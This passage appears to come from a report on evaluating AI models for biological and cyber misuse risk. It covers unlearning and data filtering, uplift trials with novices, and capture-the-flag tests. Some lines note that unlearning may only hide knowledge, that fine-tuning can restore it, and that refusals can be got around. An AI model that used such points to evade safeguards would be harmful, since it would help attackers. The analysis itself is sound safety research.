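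Reflection didn't let the models reason before answering. It counted as each model's answer whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. CWM, with 32 billion parameters, scored 64.6% on the same questions when Meta allowed it tens of thousands of words of output. The difference between CWM's score and Beam's may come entirely from the method, so it doesn't show that CWM has more knowledge of chemistry. NTI warns that such differences in method can make findings about even a single model look inconsistent. Reflection used the same method for every model in its comparison, but the method is weak elicitation for a model trained to reason at length, so the resulting score is a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capability.

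Beam did much better in biology. It scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the score of human experts. Because *Beam Model Technical Report* counts refusals on this test as wrong answers, Beam may know more than its score suggests. Reflection nevertheless rated its biological risk "Limited". In Reflection's framework, this means that the model makes no material difference compared with similar open models, not that it knows little about dangerous biology.

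Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous piece of laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial was too weak to support this. Everyone had a model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over the internet alone. It was also very small. If one user in ten could produce a good plan, a group of ten would include no such user about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). SecureBio warns against concluding that there is no risk from a study that could not have detected it.

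### If open models already know as much

Meta and Reflection both argue that a new model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. If an old model is just as helpful to an attacker, withholding the new one prevents nothing, because the attacker will use the old one. Knowledge tests are a natural basis for this comparison, since Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only evaluations that are easy to compare numerically over time and between developers. But similar scores don't establish that the models are equally helpful, which the argument requires.

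Two models with the same score may know different things. Suppose each answers 80% of the questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them will be right on 96% of the questions, so an attacker who has one model could still gain from the other if he can tell which one to believe. Small samples can also hide differences. In Meta's comparison, the margin of error on the virology test was six to eight points for each model, so a model could be noticeably better than the others and still look about the same.

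Models can also differ in ways that no question set measures. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM, so far more people have the hardware to run CWM. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. A model that knows slightly less but costs much less to use could help more attackers. Wallace and colleagues say their own comparison left out factors such as how often a model makes things up and its ease of use and further training.

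A fair comparison also requires equal elicitation. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but tested rival open models as they were, which understated what an attacker could get from the rivals. The comparison therefore overstated the added risk from gpt-oss. Meta gave no such training to any of the models it compared. If CWM would have gained more from it than the others, Meta's comparison made CWM look safer than it was.

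A more serious problem is that the baseline rises. In Meta's comparison, whose models all date from 2025, scores on the human pathogen test ranged from 31% to 48%. In *Beam Model Technical Report* they ranged from 48% to 61%, so the weakest later model roughly matched the strongest earlier one. The companies used different editions of the test, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Each new model may add only a little to the last, yet the knowledge freely available to an attacker keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level without any one standing out. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids the problem.

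Even a perfect comparison shows only that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. If the old model could already help a novice make a weapon, so could the new one. To show that its model is safe, a developer that relies on the comparison would also have to rule out the capability in the best open model, using elicitation as thorough as its own model would need.

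## Removing the knowledge to see what a model loses

Researchers can test how much a body of knowledge matters by removing it from a model and comparing the result with an otherwise identical model that still has it. Comparing models from different companies can't show this because they differ in too many other ways. If the knowledge is a prerequisite for a task, the model without it should fail.

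The failure means little unless the knowledge is really gone. The model's other abilities must also survive, because a model that can no longer write a sentence will fail the task regardless of what it knows. And the task must test more than the removed knowledge, or the experiment shows only that the removal worked.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside its questions. RMU acts on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer.

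The researchers collected hazardous text, which for biology meant scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. They picked a random direction, u, and kept it fixed. They then trained the model to reduce the sum

L = average of ‖new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖² over ordinary text,

where t is a token (a word or part of one), and old(t) and new(t) are one layer's activations before and after the change. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value, whose size depends on c, so that later layers can't process them. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were, and α sets how much that matters.

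The table shows the accuracy of three open-weight models before and after RMU. Blind guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

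After RMU, the share of biology answers that Zephyr knew, corrected for guessing, fell from about 52% to 8%. Its general knowledge barely changed, and its conversation score fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. An older method, SCRUB, cut Zephyr's biology score to 43.8% but also cut its conversation score to 1.43. If the SCRUB model then failed a biology task, nobody could tell whether it lacked the biology knowledge or could no longer hold a conversation.

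RMU still removed too much. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, although scores on college biology and computer science held up. A model that failed a virology task after RMU might therefore have failed because it lost ordinary knowledge of virology rather than hazardous knowledge. The researchers didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

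It is also doubtful that RMU removed the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to predict the answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance, which suggests real loss. But RMU changes only three layers, and the researchers concede that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later reported that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that knew no biology but could still read the questions normally might pick up such patterns and beat all three unlearned models, which scored near 30%. Their low scores suggest that RMU disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as what it can recall.

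### Filtering the training data

A model never trained on the hazardous text has much less hazardous knowledge that could remain hidden. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the data and others on a filtered version.

The full filter has two stages. Software first searches every document for terms on a list that another AI model compiled from about 24,000 documents related to the WMDP biology questions. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then examines the rest and rejects those it rates as hazardous. The filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

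In the stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The milder version used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of documents. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' scores on general knowledge, reading or common sense.

To measure the loss, the team discarded the WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining 868 questions. They did no better than chance in a harder format, where models had to rate each answer separately and couldn't compare the options.

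The team also added documents with false information about biological threats, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, part of a score on such a test reflects familiarity with the subject rather than knowledge of particular facts.

Anthropic's published result is much smaller. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed CBRN material and saw accuracy on WMDP fall from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the score above the 25% expected from guessing. With the same correction for guessing as before, the unfiltered model knew only about 12% of the answers, so there was little knowledge to remove.

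Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still filter poorly. Their most accurate classifier, a version of Claude, had been tested on documents written by AI. When they added it as a second check on the real training data, the trained model's CBRN score rose slightly. They think the real documents may have differed too much from the test documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, since a harmless document can contain a few hazardous lines. Models can learn from such fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

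Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers, but leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few passages that slip through.

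### What the models had to do afterwards

None of these experiments gave the models a long task. *The WMDP Benchmark* comes closest to claiming a result about misuse. It withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on these as well as on the public ones. The paper presents this as evidence that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. The result does show that RMU affected more than the published questions, but the withheld set also tests only question answering.

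O'Brien and colleagues also used only question-answering, as they acknowledge, and did not train their models to hold a conversation or work as agents. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure harmful knowledge. Anthropic has since described GRAM, a method intended to help control who can use a model's dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses). Anthropic tested how well models predicted the next token, not how well they performed real tasks, and has not applied the method to any Claude model.

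Rathi and Radford also had their models write answers to common health questions, which another AI model graded. The models trained with token filtering gave far worse answers. The paper reports the drop in correctness as tenfold in one passage and up to twentyfold in another. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models still followed non-medical instructions about as well as before. So the loss affects written explanations, which are closer to what a user needs, as well as answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. But each model answered only one question at a time.

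A better experiment could use a harmless task such as the cell culture. Researchers would give some novices a model trained without any text on cell culture, and others the same model trained with that text included. If both groups kept their cells alive equally often, the novices would not have needed the model's stored knowledge. If the first group did worse, the difference would show how much that knowledge helped.

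Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered twin is expensive, because both have to be good enough to be worth consulting. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is expensive and slow, and that the large companies could do it but reveal very little. OpenAI did disclose filtering hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for gpt-oss. The version that Wallace and colleagues trained in biology still beat the experts on written questions, but without an unfiltered twin's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the filter removed a lot of knowledge or hardly any.

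### Whether the knowledge stays away

Further training can restore some of the removed knowledge. This is a problem for anyone who releases an open-weight model, but it also lets researchers test whether a model lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it. If the knowledge returns after training on an unrelated subject, the model must have kept most of it.

O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Its effect wore off quickly during further training unrelated to biology. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores, which is good evidence that those models had never learned the material.

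Training on related text is a harder test, since it can teach a model the material from scratch. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU. Neither result shows that the loss is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues say that the amount of training they tested is not very large in absolute terms, and that someone who can do a little training can usually do more. They think good text on truly dangerous subjects may be harder to get than computing power, but they did not test this.

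### Stored and supplied knowledge

A model may not need to remember a fact that it can read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model had to answer from memory, while in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version.

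A model can answer these questions without having stored the facts, as long as a document supplies them. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when they were given the answer, so they had lost some of their ability to use information about the subject. If such a model fails at a task, an evaluator can't conclude that missing facts were the cause.

The open-book test was easy in two ways. The team wanted questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, so a model had to read but hardly had to reason. The team also chose the right abstract for each question, whereas a model with a search tool has to work out what to look for and which sources to trust. If a novice reports that her cell culture has turned cloudy, a model that knows the usual causes can ask about the likely ones and search for a remedy. Without any knowledge of cell culture, a model may search for the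 wrong thing, or pass on bad advice because it has nothing to compare it with. Stored knowledge may therefore still help a model find and judge information, even when it isn't needed to repeat what a page says, but none of the experiments measured this.

A search tool cannot supply what nobody has written down. Filtering training data might therefore do more lasting damage to a model's performance on questions written so that a search won't answer them, such as SecureBio's virology questions, than on questions about textbook facts.

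O'Brien and colleagues point out that when information is easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could use the search tool without it. This argument is convincing for a single fact in a readable source, but less so for a technical paper that a novice can't follow, because a model that explains the paper and applies it to her problem gives her help that the search tool doesn't.

Filtering is unlikely to remove that ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small part of the training data. A model learns to read, reason and explain from nearly all of the data. Anthropic raises a similar problem with GRAM: some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

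A low closed-book score is good evidence only about what a filtered model can do from memory, so evaluators should repeat the test with the documents an attacker could plausibly obtain. A company that runs the model on its own servers can decide who gets those documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users can give their own copy any document they have.

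## Testing whether a model's knowledge helps people do biological work

An uplift trial tests whether a model helps people by comparing those who work with it to those who work without it. Removing knowledge from a model can't test this, because it only shows what the model can no longer answer. In February 2026 two teams published large uplift trials that used many of the same models but got very different results. In one, novices working at a computer answered biology questions far more accurately with models than without. In the other, access to models did not increase how often novices completed the main sequence of tasks in a laboratory.

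### Designing a trial

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, so that apart from access to the model the groups differ only by chance. If participants could choose, the most able or determined might all choose the model, and their success would look like uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician made the assignment. The scientists who judged the results received samples from both groups mixed together, so they couldn't favour either. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

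The participants should resemble the people a capability threshold describes. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, which suits a threshold about novices with a basic relevant background. But they were paid volunteers, and a real attacker might be more determined. Participants also have to know how to use a model, or the trial will mostly measure their unfamiliarity with it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on using models before random assignment.

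It is hard to keep AI away from the comparison group. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools, although leaving them out of the analysis changed none of the conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If it scores as well as the people who used it, they may only be passing on its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio for this comparison,

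S = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better),

where a value above 1 means that people and the model achieve more together than either does separately. The laboratory trial had no such condition, because a language model can't handle cells.

Researchers should define success before they see any results, or they could choose whichever measure looks best. Hong and colleagues registered their definition in advance, which was completing three core tasks. They also set an easier milestone for each task, such as bringing the cells through one passage, because a pass or fail result doesn't show how far people got. They later lowered the pass mark for one task because participants had received too little material to reach it, but before they knew which group had done better. They counted people who dropped out as failures. Excluding them could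 have made the groups less comparable, since people may quit for reasons connected with the model.

A trial has to be long enough for people to fail, learn and try again. This one had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Ho and Berg warn that even a laboratory trial may underestimate uplift, because real attackers could take longer and be more motivated. A trial may also overestimate uplift if the task is too easy, or if the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build.

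The number of participants determines how small an effect the researchers can detect. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and the constant 8.6 gives 90% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula then gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. With a rate that low, they would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling, and about 1,800 to detect a rise of 40%.

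### Early trials of written plans

In the first large studies, people wrote plans, which are safer and cheaper to study than laboratory work. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes OpenAI's study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4. The tasks covered the whole process of creating a biological threat.

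On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive, since it could not tell whether the gains were due to chance. The title of an online post about the study, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, reflects the common mistake of treating this inconclusive result as a finding of no effect.

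Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams play attackers planning a biological attack with or without a model. According to RAND's summary, the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. The teams complained that the models refused requests and gave vague or inaccurate information, so the result may understate how much the models would have helped someone who could get around the refusals.

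Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that it showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to place the model under stricter safeguards. But Ho and Berg pointed out that the internet group's score of 25% may have made Anthropic's fivefold threshold impossible to meet.

A ratio works poorly when the comparison group already does fairly well. If a model raised scores from 25% to 90%, the ratio would be only 3.6, even though the model had closed 87% of the gap to a perfect score. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task that people rarely manage without the model, or by setting the threshold in percentage points.

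Earlier trials of this kind were also often very small, some with 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. They measured only planning, as did Reflection's 2026 trial of Beam.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology tasks from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person's results with and without models reduces the effect of differences in ability. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the long tasks. Each worked either with models or without them, and typically did one task.

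People in the model condition could use and compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Task set | Novices with the internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
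| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, one DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models. But their interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, so the 4.16 is probably one too. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and at 17% they are 17 to 83, which is 3.9 times as high. The share of correct answers rose only about 3.4 times. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common, so an odds ratio from one trial isn't directly comparable with a ratio of success rates from another.

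Novices with models beat human experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In virology, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the study was designed to give novices plenty of time.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may make a good answer worse by changing it. The trial may therefore underestimate the uplift for someone who copies the model's answer.

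On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may be able to improve on a model's answers when the questions are less structured. But some participants had found the exam's questions online, so leaked answers may account for part of the advantage. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early for this reason.

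Models did not help participants on the long-form virology task. The researchers had given every participant the paper describing the method they needed, so even the internet group started with the most important information. This resembles the open-book tests by O'Brien and colleagues, in which models that lacked biological knowledge did well once they had the relevant text. However, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is too unreliable to show that models add nothing once someone has the right paper.

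About 90% of the participants with models gave no indication that safeguards made it difficult to get information that could be misused. They may have met some refusals without mentioning them, but refusals didn't prevent a large gain.

The study's main weakness is that ten people produced all the results on the six question sets. Each answered many questions, which makes the average for those ten more precise but shows little about how much other people would differ. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than a typical novice.

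### Novices in a laboratory

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out which equipment to use and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, in which participants made a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. These tasks represent the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. A warm-up task tested whether participants could measure tiny volumes of liquid, and a final task tested whether they could measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

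*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, and gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

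In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters who had not yet seen the results predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and misjudged the gap between them. But people did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even though it depends on skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor.

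Even the nine people who completed all three core tasks did not show that they could build a virus from start to finish. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps. Participants also did the tasks separately and did not have to carry their own product through all of them, so a mistake in the DNA, for example, did not necessarily ruin their virus production.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

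The P value for the core sequence was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. The result is no evidence that models helped, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having more than doubled it.

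The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, or 1.18 times the rate in the internet group, and the models would have appeared slightly helpful. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the 6.6% success rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

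Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test to support a claim that a model is safe. Before the trial, researchers choose the smallest uplift that would matter, then they check whether the results exclude it. Vaccaro and colleagues use fivefold uplift as an example and ask for 95% power to detect it. At a baseline of 6.6%, that takes about 50 people per group, so the laboratory trial was large enough. Its interval ends well below five, which is good evidence against fivefold uplift for these novices, tasks and models. The interval doesn't exclude a doubling, which might matter a great deal for a task whose success could kill thousands of people.

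Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

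Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of participants who completed the step was higher in the model group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that started well could stay ahead for many steps in a row. When the researchers compared how far participants got in each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. A pass-or-fail result would miss this progress, which matters because participants who got further might have succeeded with more time.

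### From one task to the whole sequence

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model, which allowed for differences in skill between participants and used the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is better suited to planning the next trial than to settling whether access helps.

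A model makes people an estimated 1.42 times as likely to pass one task. For the three core tasks, the same statistical analysis gives a direct estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which is lower than the 2.9 obtained by multiplying the one-task estimate across three tasks (1.42³).

One reason is that the 1.42 describes a hypothetical typical task, not each of the three that participants did. In molecular cloning, slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so multiplying the gains on those two tasks would count the cell-culture gain twice. The rates with and without models for virus production (18% and 12%) and cloning (16% and 18%) give a combined gain of 1.5 × 0.89, or about 1.33. This assumes that success at cloning was independent of success at the other tasks, which is unlikely, because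 able people tend to do well at all of them.

Multiplying also exaggerates the uncertainty. Cubing the upper limit of 2.62 gives 18, while the direct estimate for the sequence has an upper limit of 2.35.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Novices in both trials had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models probably don't explain much. What participants had to produce matters more. At a computer, a participant could copy a model's correct answer and get full marks. In the laboratory, a participant with the same answer knew what to do next, but still had to do it without contaminating the cells or losing the sample.

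The comparison groups also had different chances of success. Experts wrote many of the computer questions so that an internet search would not answer them, and people with only the internet scored about 5%, which left plenty of room for a model to help. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group kept their cells alive using videos and online guides, so even a model that made success certain could have raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8.

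The people who wrote the test questions had also described each problem in expert terms, whereas laboratory participants had to notice and describe problems themselves. About 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown a model what they could not put into words. Hong and colleagues think that participants may not have known how to use the models well. But people who used models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that more use wouldn't help, because people whose cells kept dying may have asked for more help.

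A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, which is minor compared with the days an incorrect DNA sequence can waste in a laboratory before anyone discovers the mistake. Models often made such errors in molecular cloning, the only task that fewer people completed with models than without. The model group was ahead at every step of cloning until the last, where it fell behind. The models may have helped people start the work without being accurate enough to help them finish it.

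The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work doesn't seem to have felt harder to the people who lost confidence in their models.

Time limits probably reduced success in both laboratory groups. Someone who took six weeks to keep cells alive had only two left to produce a virus, and nobody could start measuring RNA until the 23rd session. An attacker might have no deadline. If models mainly make people faster, as they seem to have done in cell culture, a trial with a deadline could show a larger gain than one that lets everyone continue until they succeed. But a deadline too short for almost everyone would keep the trial from detecting the gain,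 as may have happened with the core sequence.

Models can greatly increase what novices can find out and explain while making much less difference to what they can do by hand. A developer therefore can't use the 4.16 figure from the computer study to predict what novices would achieve in a laboratory, and the laboratory result doesn't prove that the computer study was wrong.

### Other laboratory studies

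Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done laboratory biology. Participants had to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a small protein fragment, using either the internet alone or the internet and a reasoning model. The team reports that such studies can take months to plan and run well. Hong and colleagues count the pilot among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both.

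The UK government's AI Security Institute found a larger effect, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, which is better evidence than a specialist's opinion of the text. But writing a workable protocol is different from carrying it out, and a large gain in writing is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found in tasks done at a computer.

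Transformer also reports the AI Security Institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. That finding alone doesn't show uplift, because some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded without one. The institute also found models more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares models with such experts on writing chemistry and biology protocols. These comparisons show how good the models' advice is, but measuring how much novices gain from it requires a trial with a comparison group.

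### Users with more training

People who already have some training may gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more than the students, although neither gain was conclusive. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written protocols with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best protocol was not fully workable. The trial tested planning, so it does not show whether the biologists had the practical skills to fix the remaining mistakes in a laboratory.

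In an account of the Active Site trial published by the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors wants researchers to start designing expert trials now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices. A trial about novel weapons would also need closer oversight and a new definition of success, because there is no established procedure to compare the results with.

### Keeping up with newer models

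Both of the large trials tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants received GPT-5 in August, too late to affect the result much. Newer models might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Tools that combine models with specialised biology software could also help. The trials can't show how much any of this would change the results.

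The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, by METR's account, and took four people more than a year. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial's cost is within the range of the larger question sets, although a question set is easier to reuse. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the organisers have recruited people. METR's author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money and proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between.

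Those trials could also show whether the quicker tests are any use. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on several benchmarks,

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where each B is a score and each β is how much that score contributes. A developer could then run a full trial only when the prediction was worrying. However, researchers would need results from many comparable trials to estimate the contributions. The two large trials can't supply them, because they used similar models and measured different things.

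Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve and suggests extending the method to people with more training and to chemical synthesis. A repeat would be easier to interpret because researchers now know roughly how well novices do with the internet alone. They could choose tasks that more people complete, or recruit enough participants to detect a smaller gain.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a much larger effect, fivefold uplift. The increase in risk would plausibly be smaller than the uplift because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill and some outbreaks would happen without any help from AI. Such a finding could still arrive in time for a developer to tighten the safeguards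 on a model it runs on its own servers. But as METR's author acknowledges, waiting for the next trial doesn't work for a release that a developer can't reverse.

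## Testing cyber capability, from security questions to full attacks

A model can attack a computer without anyone's help, whereas participants in the cell-culture trial had to handle the cells themselves even when they had correct advice. A developer can connect the model to a machine where it types commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. Developers call such a model an agent.

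An agent also gets feedback on its mistakes sooner. A novice in a lab may need days to discover that her culture is contaminated, whereas a failed exploit usually produces an error within seconds, and the agent can try again with little effort.

The gap between knowing and doing is therefore narrower in cyber, but it still exists. A real attacker has to get into a network whose owners may be watching, find a way around unfamiliar systems, and turn access into money or damage. Cyber tests differ mainly in how much of this they include.

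### Questions and puzzles

The simplest tests are sets of questions, such as WMDP's multiple-choice section on cybersecurity. A model needs to know how a kind of flaw works before it can exploit it, but a model that picks the right description of a flaw may still be unable to find that flaw in a program it has never seen.

Two models with the same score on knowledge questions can differ greatly in what they can do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra both scored 84.8% on 400 WMDP questions, without breaking the score down by subject. In another test, the two models had to break 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, all but one through flaws that the makers didn't yet know about. Astra broke ten and Sol broke one.

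In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to get past a security protection to find the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes giving the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools. OpenAI uses only professional-level challenges that require at least two linked steps and more than copying a textbook example.

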